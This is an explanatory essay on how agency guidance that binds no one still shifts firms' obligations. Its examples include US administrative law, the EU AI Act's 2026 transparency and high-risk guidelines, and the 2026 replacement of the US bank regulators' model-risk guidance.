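# How Interpretive Guidance Loosens or Tightens AI Obligations

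## What is interpretive guidance, and how does it differ from binding law?

On 17 April 2026, the three main US bank regulators replaced a 15-year-old document on how banks should manage the risks of their quantitative models with a new one that leaves out generative AI, without any change in statute. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

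Guidance is a published statement, without the force of law, of how an agency reads a law or will apply it. Agencies issue a lot of it because statutes leave many terms open, and an agency has to decide what those terms cover before it can supervise anyone. According to *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms* (2022), a Yale Law Journal article, guidance makes up the vast majority of US regulatory output, though nobody has a reliable count.

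### The ladder of instruments

The American hierarchy starts with the statute, an act of Congress. The legislative rule ranks next. It is a regulation that an agency issues under power delegated by Congress. The agency must normally first publish a proposal, take public comments and answer them, a process called notice and comment. Once final, the rule binds like a statute.

Everything below binding law is guidance, and US law recognises two kinds. Courts still use the definitions in the Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947). An interpretive rule tells the public how the agency interprets a statute or regulation it administers. A policy statement tells the public in advance how the agency plans to use a discretionary power, such as which violations it will pursue first.

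An interpretive rule can concern a very minor point. *The Interpretive Rule Exemption* (1982), a note in the Indiana Law Review, describes a 1952 case about wine made from the boysen variety of blackberry. The US tax authorities had let the Gibson Wine Company call it blackberry wine, but later announced that it must be labelled "boysenberry wine". The court accepted that the authorities had merely explained the existing labelling law. One judge dissented, seeing nothing in that law that needed explaining.

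US law has no separate category for FAQs, bulletins or staff letters. Their classification depends on whether the content interprets a law or announces a policy, not on the format. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve's counterpart to the OCC bulletin, is a one-page letter to the regional Reserve Banks signed by one division director.

The EU's AI Act is a regulation, a law that Parliament and the Council (the member states' ministers) pass on a proposal from the European Commission. A regulation can empower the Commission to adopt two kinds of binding follow-up measure. Delegated acts amend or supplement details of the law, and Parliament or the Council can block them by objecting. Implementing acts set uniform conditions for carrying out the law, and a committee of member-state officials usually oversees their adoption. Commission guidelines and FAQs rank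 below the regulation and both kinds of act.

| Instrument | Who makes it | By what procedure | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| US statute | Congress | Both chambers pass a bill; the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto | Everyone in its scope, agencies included |
| US legislative rule | An agency, under delegated power | Notice and comment, then normally a 30-day wait | Firms, the public and the agency itself |
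| US interpretive rule | An agency | Publication; no comment required | Neither the public nor the courts; lawyers dispute how far it binds the agency |
| US policy statement | An agency | Publication; no comment required | Nobody outside the agency |
| US FAQ or staff letter | A division or official of an agency | Posting or mailing | Nobody outside the agency |
| EU regulation | Parliament and Council | Ordinary legislative procedure, on a Commission proposal | Everyone in its scope, directly, in every member state |
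| EU delegated act | The Commission, where a law empowers it | Adoption, then a period in which Parliament or Council may object | Everyone whom the amended law binds |
| EU implementing act | Usually the Commission, where a law empowers it | Usually an opinion from a committee of member-state officials | Everyone it addresses |
| Commission guidelines | The Commission | Whatever the law in question prescribes | Neither firms nor courts |
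| Commission FAQ | Commission staff | Publication on a website | Nobody |

The last column simplifies the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), a briefing for members of Congress, reports wide agreement that policy statements are not binding, but less agreement about interpretive rules. It is harder still to say whether guidance binds an agency's own staff. In interviews for *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, officials at the US agencies for workplace safety, employment discrimination and immigration thought that guidance must be able to bind front-line employees, since otherwise each inspector would apply the law differently. Some courts have held that guidance cannot bind them. For the Food and Drug Administration, Congress settled the question with a statute that forbids employees to depart from the agency's guidance without a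 justification and a supervisor's agreement.

Titles can also mislead. In its regulation *Use of supervisory guidance* (2021), the Federal Reserve notes that "guidelines" can create binding obligations when a statute specifically authorises them. Regulators have also used binding rules to commit themselves not to treat guidance as binding. In 2018 the bank regulators issued a joint statement that their guidance lacks the force of law. They later turned it into formal rules, the FDIC (the federal deposit insurer) in its *Role of Supervisory Guidance* and the Federal Reserve in the 2021 regulation, which makes the statement binding on its own board. In the version for credit unions, *Statement Clarifying the Role of Supervisory Guidance*, the National Credit Union Administration promises that examiners will not criticise an institution for "non-compliance" with guidance.

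### Why American guidance needs no public comment

The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* reproduces section 553 of the 1946 act, which sets out how US agencies make rules. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, citing its legal authority and giving either the proposed text or a description of the issues. It then accepts and considers written comments from anyone interested. It publishes the final rule with a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose, and the rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later.

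Section 553(b)(A) exempts interpretive rules, policy statements, and rules about an agency's internal organisation and procedure from notice and comment. Section 553(d) also exempts interpretive rules and policy statements from the 30-day wait. The Congressional Research Service notes that other procedural statutes, including the Regulatory Flexibility Act and the Paperwork Reduction Act, do not apply to guidance either. The agency must still publish interpretations and policies of general application in the Federal Register and let any interested person petition for a change.

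A Senate committee document from 1945 explains that the exemption was meant to encourage agencies to make the exempt rules. These rules varied so much that it seemed wise to leave the procedure to each agency, and anyone who objected to one could petition the agency to reconsider. The document adds that courts would have full power to review a rule that merely interprets a statute, whereas legislative rules involve far more agency discretion. *The Interpretive Rule Exemption* gives the most weight to the wish for openness. Agencies interpret their statutes whether or not they publish their interpretations. If publishing required a full round of comment, they might "go underground" and keep their views in private instructions to staff.

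That argument still holds up reasonably well. The exemption also assumed that a document with no binding force would have little effect, and that assumption has held up less well. By 1977 the legal scholar Michael Asimow had concluded that interpretive rules and policy statements often have a substantial impact on large parts of the public. In March 1982 the Senate passed a bill to withdraw the exemption from any generally applicable interpretive rule that substantially altered the rights or obligations of people outside the agency. The bill never became law, and the exemption remains unchanged. The exemption is also hard to apply in practice because guidance is at times barely distinguishable from binding rules, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure. A firm that thinks an agency has disguised a binding rule as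 guidance can ask a court to rule on the question.

A long dispute over mortgage-loan officers established that the exemption from notice and comment also covers reversals. Under the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, employers owe many workers overtime pay, but not those in "administrative" jobs. In 1999 and 2001, Department of Labor officials wrote letters concluding that loan officers were not administrative employees, so employers owed them overtime. The department rewrote its regulation in 2004 through notice and comment. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, then asked for a new interpretation, and in 2006 the department issued a letter concluding that loan officers were exempt from overtime. In 2010 it withdrew that letter and returned to its earlier view. The department did not seek comment on any of the letters or on the 2010 reversal.

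The association sued, relying on appeals court decisions that barred an agency from significantly revising a settled interpretation of its own regulation without notice and comment. All nine Supreme Court justices ruled against it in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015). The majority reasoned that because an agency needs no comment period to issue an interpretive rule, it needs none to amend or repeal one. The majority added that this convenience has a drawback for agencies, since interpretive rules lack the force of law and carry less weight in court.

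### Why the EU AI Act requires guidelines

The American statute permits agencies to issue guidance, while the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to write it. Under *Article 96*, as published by the Commission, it "shall develop guidelines" on the Act's practical implementation. These must cover, among other subjects, the definition of an AI system, the prohibited practices, the requirements for high-risk systems and the transparency duties. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, also requires the Commission to explain by 1 August 2027 how manufacturers can comply with both the AI Act and existing EU product legislation without duplicating work.

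The article also requires the Commission to involve the European AI Board, where the member states sit, and to pay particular attention to smaller companies and local public authorities. The Commission must take account of the state of the art and of relevant technical standards. Member states can ask it to update the guidelines. Parliament and the Council have no right to object to guidelines, although they can object to a delegated act.

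The case for such a mandate is mostly about uniformity. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, and national authorities enforce much of the AI Act, so each authority could interpret a loosely worded duty differently. Timing also matters. The Act's transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, applied from 2 August 2026. On 20 July, in the communication that carried the draft *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the European Commission said clarity was essential for companies with the date so close. It added that it could formally adopt the guidelines only once all the language versions were ready, and that they would apply only from then. The start date of the duties did not depend on that adoption. When the Commission published the adopted text, it addressed the guidelines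 to national authorities as well as companies and said the aim was consistent, uniform compliance.

In its FAQ on the guidelines for general-purpose AI models (models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks), the European Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act with authority. The Court usually does so when a national court refers a question to it during a dispute. Until then, the Commission will base its enforcement on its own reading.

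The Act and the Commission's guidelines set different thresholds for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable and so belongs in the "systemic risk" category, which brings extra safety duties. The Commission needs a delegated act to change that threshold. A lower threshold, found only in the guidelines, is used to identify general-purpose models. A model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP will normally count as one if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission can change this threshold by publishing new guidelines.

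### Loosening, tightening and two things that resemble them

An agency loosens a duty when it changes its guidance so that the duty covers or demands less, and tightens it when it does the opposite. The Department of Labor's 2006 letter loosened the overtime duty by excluding loan officers, and the 2010 document tightened it by including them again. The 1938 statute and the 2004 regulation did not change.

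Agencies follow the same procedure whether guidance loosens or tightens obligations. Loosening is slightly easier with legislative rules, because under section 553(d) a rule that relieves a restriction can take effect at once, while one that adds a burden normally takes effect only after 30 days. The Department of Justice explained in 1947 that people who benefit from a change need no time to prepare for it.

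The first guidance on a new law is harder to classify as loosening or tightening, since there is no earlier reading to compare it with. Under the Commission's guidelines, for example, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Act contains no such threshold. Those who think the Act covers most serious fine-tuning will see this as a loosening, while those who think it was never meant to reach fine-tuners will see a clarification. They disagree about what the statute means, which only a court can settle.

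An agency can also relieve firms of a duty by declining to enforce it or by getting it repealed, and both are easy to mistake for a new interpretation. An agency that relieves firms by reinterpreting the law is asserting that the law does not cover their conduct. If the agency is wrong, a firm that relied on the interpretation may have been breaking the law all along. Congress sometimes protects firms against this, as it did for employers who rely on the Department of Labor's interpretations of the overtime law.

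Enforcement discretion is an agency's choice not to enforce a duty that still exists in law. The firm remains in breach, the agency can change its mind, and its promise does not bind anyone else who has the right to sue. The first year of the EU's duties for general-purpose models is a mild example. The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Act delayed fines until August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, made a further concession to companies that had joined the code of practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show compliance. If they did not carry out every commitment immediately, the office would presume good faith and work with them, but their legal duties still applied.

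Repealing a binding rule removes the duty it created, and generally requires the same procedure used to make the rule. A US agency must go through notice and comment again to abolish a legislative rule. To amend the AI Act in 2026, the EU needed a Commission proposal, which went to the national parliaments, and an opinion from the European Central Bank. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council also had to agree. Reversing any part of that amendment would take another law. By contrast, the Department of Labor reversed its guidance on loan officers twice in eleven years, each time with a single document.

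## How can a document that binds no one change what firms must do?

The Department of Labor's 2010 document on loan officers did not bind any employer. But a bank that still paid its loan officers no overtime now knew that the department considered it in breach of the 1938 statute, and that it might have to defend its own reading in court. Guidance generally works by picking one of several readings of the law, which most firms then find cheaper to follow than to fight.

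### The moves available to an agency

An agency can fill the gaps in a statute in a few ways. Several of the examples below come from *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), a study of US agencies by Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo.

- Define a word in the statute. The AI Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing" people, things or events, and the European Commission counts people who never existed but plausibly could have.
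- Set a number and presume that whatever falls on one side of it is in order. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced levels of contamination in food below which it would not act against producers.
- Choose how firms measure something. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) indicated which toxicity factor, a figure for how harmful a substance is, companies could use when they sought approval for cleaning up certain toxic substances.
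- Leave a category out. The Commission does not apply the duty to mark AI-generated text to source code.
- Grant a grace period. Until the industry has a standard tool for detecting watermarks in AI output, the Commission lets providers rely on their own tools, as long as these work with other providers' tools.
- Recognise a safe harbour. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) write "no-action letters", in which they promise not to refer a particular transaction for enforcement.
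- Withdraw a document. The Department of Labor did this in 2010 with its letter on loan officers, and the Commission has reserved the right to do the same with its guidelines on AI transparency.

Courts later struck down the FDA and EPA documents, partly because each one bound the agency itself. A definition, a number or a measuring method can loosen or tighten a duty. Exclusions, grace periods and safe harbours loosen a duty as written, although a safe harbour can also pressure firms that stay outside it.

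### The transparency guidelines of July 2026

The Commission made most of these moves in a single document, the guidelines on Article 50 of the AI Act published on 20 July 2026. Article 50 requires providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market under their own name, to make sure people know when they are dealing with the system. If the system generates text, images, audio or video, providers must also mark the output in a form that software can read and make it detectable as AI-made. Deployers, who use an AI system professionally, must label deepfakes and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest. They must also inform people whose emotions they read with AI or whom they sort by biometric data. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

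The Act's definition of a deepfake covers content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Because the labelling duty is meant to reduce impersonation, deception and fraud, the European Commission infers that a subject counts as "existing" if it resembles something that "exists, can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed in reality". A photorealistic portrait of an invented person can therefore be a deepfake, while depictions of dragons, elephants driving cars or people flying unaided cannot, as long as they have no potential to mislead.

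The Commission's May consultation draft went slightly further. It required only that the subject could exist or could once have existed, according to *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The final text also requires plausibility, but *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, still calls the approach strict.

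The guidance is strict. On an ordinary reading of the definition, an invented face resembles no existing person and needs no label. A court that wants every word to have an effect could also ask what "existing" adds, since the requirement that content falsely appear authentic already excludes dragons. But a faked video of a riot that never took place does not show an existing event either, and a labelling duty that missed it would be of little use. Both readings are reasonable, so it matters a great deal who interprets the definition first.

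Content counts as a deepfake only if it would falsely appear authentic. That depends on the context and the likely audience, not on the deployer's intentions. A film scene with real actors in front of an AI-generated ancient city is not a deepfake, because cinema audiences expect such backgrounds, but a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff is.

The Commission also tightens the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Article 50(1) requires only that disclosure, but the guidelines add that AI agents, which can make bookings or negotiate contracts for a user, must disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". An agent that emails a hotel would have to identify itself as AI and name the person it is acting for. The Commission justifies this by the need to know who delegated authority and who answers for the consequences. The concern is sensible, but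 this requirement is harder to find in the Act's text than anything else in the guidelines. If a provider cannot tell in advance whether its agent will interact with people, it should build the agent to disclose itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely.

The Act lifts the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". It also excludes systems open to the general public, where children, elderly people or others might not realise what they are talking to. The exception covers a coding assistant sold only to professional developers but not an ordinary customer-service chatbot.

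The Commission's guidelines mostly loosen the Act's marking obligations. The Act itself exempts standard editing, changes that do not substantially alter the user's input, and systems authorised by law for fighting crime. The guidelines also exclude source code, single words and captions, messages that pass only between machines, and intermediate steps in making a film or a game. They exempt some "industrial" or business-to-business output too, if it meets three conditions. The output must be strictly technical, such as an engineering design. Only a limited, predefined group of professionals inside the provider's and deployer's organisations may see it. The company must not intend it to be shared externally and must have safeguards against leaks.

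Content that people consume as the system generates it, such as in a virtual-reality game, may also go unmarked, but only if no one records it, marking is technically unfeasible, and the people exposed know that they are seeing AI output.

The argument for these exclusions has the same form as the argument about deepfakes. Marking is meant to prevent deception, so the Commission reads the duty as not aimed at content that deceives nobody. It uses this purpose to read "existing" broadly and "text" narrowly. The narrow reading is awkward for source code, because the Commission itself defines text as sequences of characters that humans can read and interpret, and programmers read code.

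The 2026 amendment to the Act gave firms until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of generative systems already on the market. The Commission's guidelines add that firms need not mark or label content they generated before 2 August 2026. But firms do need to label a text on a matter of public interest if they generated it before that date and published it later.

Firms can show that they comply with the marking and labelling duties by following a voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content, published in June 2026. Authorities will concentrate on whether companies that sign the code keep to it. Companies that do not sign can comply in another way, but the Commission expects them to explain how, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

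### The draft on high-risk systems

The Act's heaviest duties, including risk management and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists the relevant uses, in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and public benefits. Changing the list requires a delegated act. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that falls within a listed use if the system meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a "preparatory task" to an assessment.

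The Act does not define a preparatory task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, identifies one by the system's role in the decision and its closeness to the final human judgement. Suppose an official is deciding on a claim for public benefits. A system that supplies the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines is doing preparatory work, because it does not evaluate the case. A system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case plays a "decisive role", so its provider cannot use the exemption for preparatory tasks, even though the official makes the decision.

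Much of the draft is similarly strict. The Commission reads the exemptions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. Nor does splitting it into harmless-looking modules, since the Commission assesses linked components, including those of AI agents, as a whole. If a provider markets a general-purpose system for a broad range of uses without consistently excluding the high-risk ones, the Commission treats the system as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

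Elsewhere the draft's interpretations favor firms. A tool that assesses the creditworthiness of companies is not high-risk, even if it takes into account the owner who backs a company loan. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to look for money laundering is not acting on behalf of the police, so it stays outside the law-enforcement category. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for is performing a narrow procedural task, another of the four conditions, but software that ranks the applicants is not.

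*Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page on the European Commission's help desk for the AI Act, lists the guidelines as a draft, open for comment until 23 July 2026 and awaiting formal adoption. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended the consultation by a month and promised a final version by the end of 2026. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

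Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act* already tells clients that using the draft guidelines as a roadmap is "the only sensible approach" for most businesses. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects the guidelines to become a benchmark for the national authorities that will enforce the Act. Secure Privacy adds that a company whose classification contradicts the guidelines will need a well-reasoned file to support it.

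### Why firms follow guidance

Parrillo wanted to explain this kind of behaviour in the United States. For a project supported by the Administrative Conference (ACUS), he interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes each. Together they covered eight areas of regulation, and nearly half were experts on either the EPA or the FDA. Nearly half worked in industry, about a quarter were career officials, and about a fifth worked for NGOs and unions. Parrillo began with contacts at ACUS, asked each interviewee for further names, and kept the interviews open-ended.

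Interviews are a good way to find out about a practice that leaves few written traces, but they cannot measure how common anything is. The sample was also full of insiders, since 93 of the 135 interviewees were current or former agency officials, including 58 of the 100 who worked outside the agencies.

Parrillo found four reasons firms follow guidance. One is that they need the agency's approval before they can sell a product or collect a payment. The pressure grows with the value of the approval, the uncertainty about getting it, the cost of reapplying after a refusal and the agency's power to delay. Drug companies follow FDA guidance when they design studies that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A former senior FDA official gave two rules for getting a drug approved: "first, find out what FDA wants" and "second, do it and don't argue". A trade association official said that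 companies seeking approval almost always follow even draft guidance.

The best evidence that the legal structure creates this pressure comes from comparisons. A pesticide maker must register a product with the EPA before selling it, and at that stage does whatever the agency's guidance suggests. Once it has the registration, which the EPA can cancel only through a lengthy proceeding, the same company can refuse the same office's suggestions. Carmakers also comply, because they cannot ship a new model until the EPA certifies its emissions. A paper mill renewing its air permit can resist more, because the old permit stays valid until the new one arrives.

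Another reason is continuous monitoring. A bank or factory under constant inspection will eventually break some rule, and following guidance helps it build goodwill with the agency before then. Firms also employ growing numbers of compliance officers, whose training and careers give them a stake in good relations with the regulator. Parrillo traces their rise mainly to federal sentencing guidelines and prosecutors rather than to regulatory agencies. The remaining reason is fear of enforcement, which depends on the chance of detection, the cost of the proceeding whatever its result, the chance of losing and the size of the penalty. In some fields, a firm cannot get a hearing before anyone independent of the enforcers without taking a prohibitive risk, so it does its best to avoid being accused.

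Guidance has little influence on firms when these factors are weak. Interviewees' examples were workplace safety outside large firms, the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection work, financial regulation of most non-banks, and water pollution by firms that never applied for a permit.

Firms need no such pressure to follow guidance that loosens a duty, since it lets them do what they already wanted to do. They only need to trust it. American courts do not allow agencies to promise complete protection through guidance, but the protection is often close to complete. The SEC appears never to have proceeded against anyone who relied on a no-action letter in good faith. A lawyer at a Fortune 100 company put the protection from EPA guidance at 98%, "not 100%".

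Parrillo also asks whether agencies mean to coerce firms. In an influential 1992 article, the law professor Robert Anthony argued that they often did, disguising binding rules as guidance to avoid notice and comment. Parrillo agrees that firms often have no practical choice but to follow guidance, but concludes that agencies are not normally acting in bad faith. The pressure comes from approval schemes and penalties that Congress created, which officials cannot remove when they publish guidance.

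Officials can let individual firms depart from guidance, but Parrillo found that they sometimes refuse. Competitors, NGOs and members of Congress complain about exceptions, and each exception invites more requests, which take staff time to evaluate. Parrillo is more troubled by officials who refuse simply because they are convinced that the guidance is right. In such cases, he thinks, the agency should have made a legislative rule.

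The interviewees were mostly current and former officials, who may well take a generous view of officials' motives, though some suspected FDA staff of using guidance to get around a rule the White House had approved. But the explanation of the pressure does not depend on motives, since the pesticide maker stops complying once it has its registration, whatever the EPA's staff intend.

Parrillo studied only American agencies, and the AI Act fits this pattern unevenly. The transparency duties require no pre-approval, and each provider judges for itself whether the Article 6(3) exemption covers its system. The remaining pressures to follow guidance are fines, compliance departments and relationships with regulators. These should strongly affect a company like OpenAI or Google, which deals with the Commission constantly, but may have very little effect on a small advertising agency that posts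 unlabelled synthetic faces, unless somebody complains.

### The case for guidance, and the complaint

The best argument for guidance is that firms themselves want to know how the regulator reads the law before they invest. The former FDA official imagined a company's relief at learning that the agency would reject its study design "before I spent $100 million on it". Guidance also helps an agency treat competitors alike, which is much of why officials dislike making exceptions. Parrillo suggests that officials give written reasons for each exception and then make the same exception in all similar cases. Many agencies try to do this, but it takes money and senior officials' time.

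An agency can issue guidance faster than a binding rule, but nothing guarantees that it will, which weakens speed as an argument for guidance. Joe Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission missed its initial February 2026 deadline for the high-risk guidelines and produced only a draft in May. It published the transparency guidelines 13 days before the transparency duties began.

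Critics object that if firms must follow guidance in practice, exempting it from notice and comment denies them a say in the rules. This objection is weaker for the Commission's transparency guidelines. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission released guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* records two public consultations, one in September 2025, before drafting, and one on the draft from 8 May to 3 June 2026.

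A company that finds guidance too strict can ask for an exception in its own case. When guidance loosens a duty too much, Parrillo points out, there is usually nobody to ask for stricter treatment in individual cases on behalf of the people the duty protects, because NGOs lack the money, information or legal right to take part. Parrillo recommends consulting NGOs before the agency issues the document. Anyone who wanted AI-written source code to carry a mark had under four weeks in 2026 to comment on the draft. They can still complain to a national authority under the Act, but that authority will have the Commission's guidelines to consult.

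## How did bank and securities regulators change duties through guidance?

Parrillo lists constant inspection among the reasons firms follow guidance, and it is normal in banking. The Federal Reserve keeps full-time examiners at the largest banks, and every other bank expects another examination. From 2011 to 2026, regulators used their influence from these examinations to shape how banks tested their quantitative models, mostly through one letter, which they then replaced with a much weaker one.

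### What the regulators expected from 2011

Banks use models to decide which loans to approve, what a portfolio is worth and how much capital to hold against losses. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many of these models underestimated how far different investments could fall together in a crash. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion column in American Banker, partly blames banks where nobody independent challenged the results.

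In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on managing "model risk", which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7 and the OCC numbered Bulletin 2011-12. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. The regulators relied on their general power to examine whether banks operate safely and soundly, and they used the guidance to explain how they interpreted that standard for models.

The central idea was "effective challenge", meaning that people with the right incentives, competence and influence should examine each model critically and be able to get it changed. They also had to validate it. For a model that predicts mortgage defaults, they would check whether its design and data suited the purpose, compare its predictions with the defaults that followed, and keep checking as the housing market changed.

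*Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, includes a comparison showing that the text went into much more detail than that. The regulators discussed validators' reporting lines and pay, the back-testing of trading-loss estimates, checks on computer code, yearly reviews of policy and a list of tasks for internal auditors. *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, from the consultancy Patomak, adds to this list a "model owner", an annual review and explicit duties for the board.

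### How the letter became a standard

The Federal Reserve maintained that its supervisory letters were not binding, but it wrote in its 2011 letter on model risk that "all banks should ensure" that their internal policies matched the letter's principles and expectations. According to Davis Polk, a law firm, examiners long treated this guidance as if it had the force of law. Orrick, another law firm, describes substantial spending by banks on regular validation, documentation and separate model-risk departments.

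Both firms advise banks, and examination reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot count how often examiners relied on the letter. But the OCC conceded part of the point in 2025, when it told community banks, which are small local lenders, that they did not have to validate their models every year. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* recounts that examiners would not criticise these banks solely for how often they validated models if their approach suited their risks. The 2011 text had called for an annual review, which in practice seems to have become a requirement for annual validation.

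By then the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, had already concluded that SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel agency rules by a fast-track resolution. Senator Thom Tillis had asked about the letter's status in April 2019, and the GAO answered that October in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Supervision and Regulation Letter 11-7* (2019).

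The Congressional Review Act uses the Administrative Procedure Act's definition of a rule, which is an agency statement with future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. SR 11-7 easily met this definition because the Federal Reserve had issued it to set expectations for how banks would handle models from then on. The Federal Reserve replied that its letters impose no binding requirements. The GAO did not dispute this but considered it irrelevant. According to the act's legislative history, it covers guidance documents even when they don't require notice and comment.

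The harder question was whether SR 11-7 fell under an exception for an agency's own procedures, which applies only if they do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. The GAO decided that SR 11-7 did affect outsiders substantially, because it could lead banks to change how they underwrite loans and set their capital. The GAO drew on a 1994 appeals court decision about an unpublished government paper that changed how officials valued natural gas products for royalties. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2019) records that on the same day the GAO found that two other Federal Reserve letters were rules and that a third was not, because it dealt with the agency's own procedure.

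The GAO's decision meant that the Federal Reserve should have sent SR 11-7 to Congress eight years earlier, before using it. The GAO was not calling the letter a disguised legislative rule, because a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act need not bind anyone. According to an American Banker column, the decision meant more than this, namely that SR 11-7 carried "full supervisory expectation regardless of its label". Banks went on following the letter for more than six years after the decision. By the GAO's reasoning, the 2026 replacement is probably a rule too, since it also encourages banks to change how they operate, this time mostly by doing less.

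### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC jointly issued a new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC). It keeps the basic parts of the old guidance, including effective challenge and the three kinds of validation, but drops most of the detail.

| | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
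|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | A "complex" quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theories |
| Which banks | Sources differ: all banks, or mainly those with $1 billion or more in assets | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |
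| If a bank does not comply | Examiners often treated the text as binding | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |
| Further work on AI | None announced | A request for information "in the near future" |
| Review cycle | Annual review | No fixed cycle |
| Who validates | Detailed expectations about independence | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |

The new definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory. A filter that flags every transfer above a set amount is probably no longer a model. The agencies do not define "complex", so each bank will decide many borderline cases for itself. Banks also decide which of their models are immaterial, and they may do little more with those than list them, monitor their performance and check whether they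 become material.

The $30 billion threshold excludes the great majority of American banks, though the agencies add that the guidance may be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models or unusual activities. How much this changes depends on the previous threshold, which sources disagree about. Orrick puts it at $1 billion. Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy, found no threshold in the 2011 guidance, and Patomak describes that guidance as covering all banks. The $1 billion figure probably comes from the FDIC, which applied its own threshold when it adopted the guidance in 2017.

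In 2026 the agencies wrote into the guidance itself that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Their existing rules on the role of guidance, which a footnote cites, already pointed that way, but examiners could still cite the 2011 text, a long document full of "should". The 2026 guidance also removed most of what examiners could cite. Davis Polk calls these changes a deliberate departure from how the agencies had enforced the 2011 text.

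In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI models and agentic ones, which take actions themselves. Their only stated reason is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI stays within scope. A bank therefore has federal guidance on how to validate a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan applications, but not a language model that does the same job, even though the language model is harder to validate. The agencies tell banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for anything outside the guidance.

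The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering and did not replace it. That statement had given banks some assurance that they could avoid duplicate testing and update their systems quickly. Banks that use such models now fall under the general text, without those assurances.

### The duty that survives

Another footnote to the 2026 guidance preserves the agencies' power to act against "violations of law or unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. The 2011 letter grew out of the duty to avoid such practices. Federal statute lets regulators order a bank to stop an unsafe or unsound practice but does not define the phrase, and nothing in the 2026 guidance exempts AI from that duty.

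An examiner would now have to make the case differently. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent approve refunds and has never tested how often it approves fraudulent ones. If examiners had applied SR 11-7 to the agent, they could have pointed to the missing validation and left the bank to justify the omission. Now an examiner has to argue from the facts that running the agent untested is unsafe or unsound. That is fairly easy after large losses but much harder before them, when supervision is supposed to help.

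The footnote will also have little effect if examiners are reluctant to criticise banks at all. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged the regulators to scrap other recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate supervisory criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The senator worries that those policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks.

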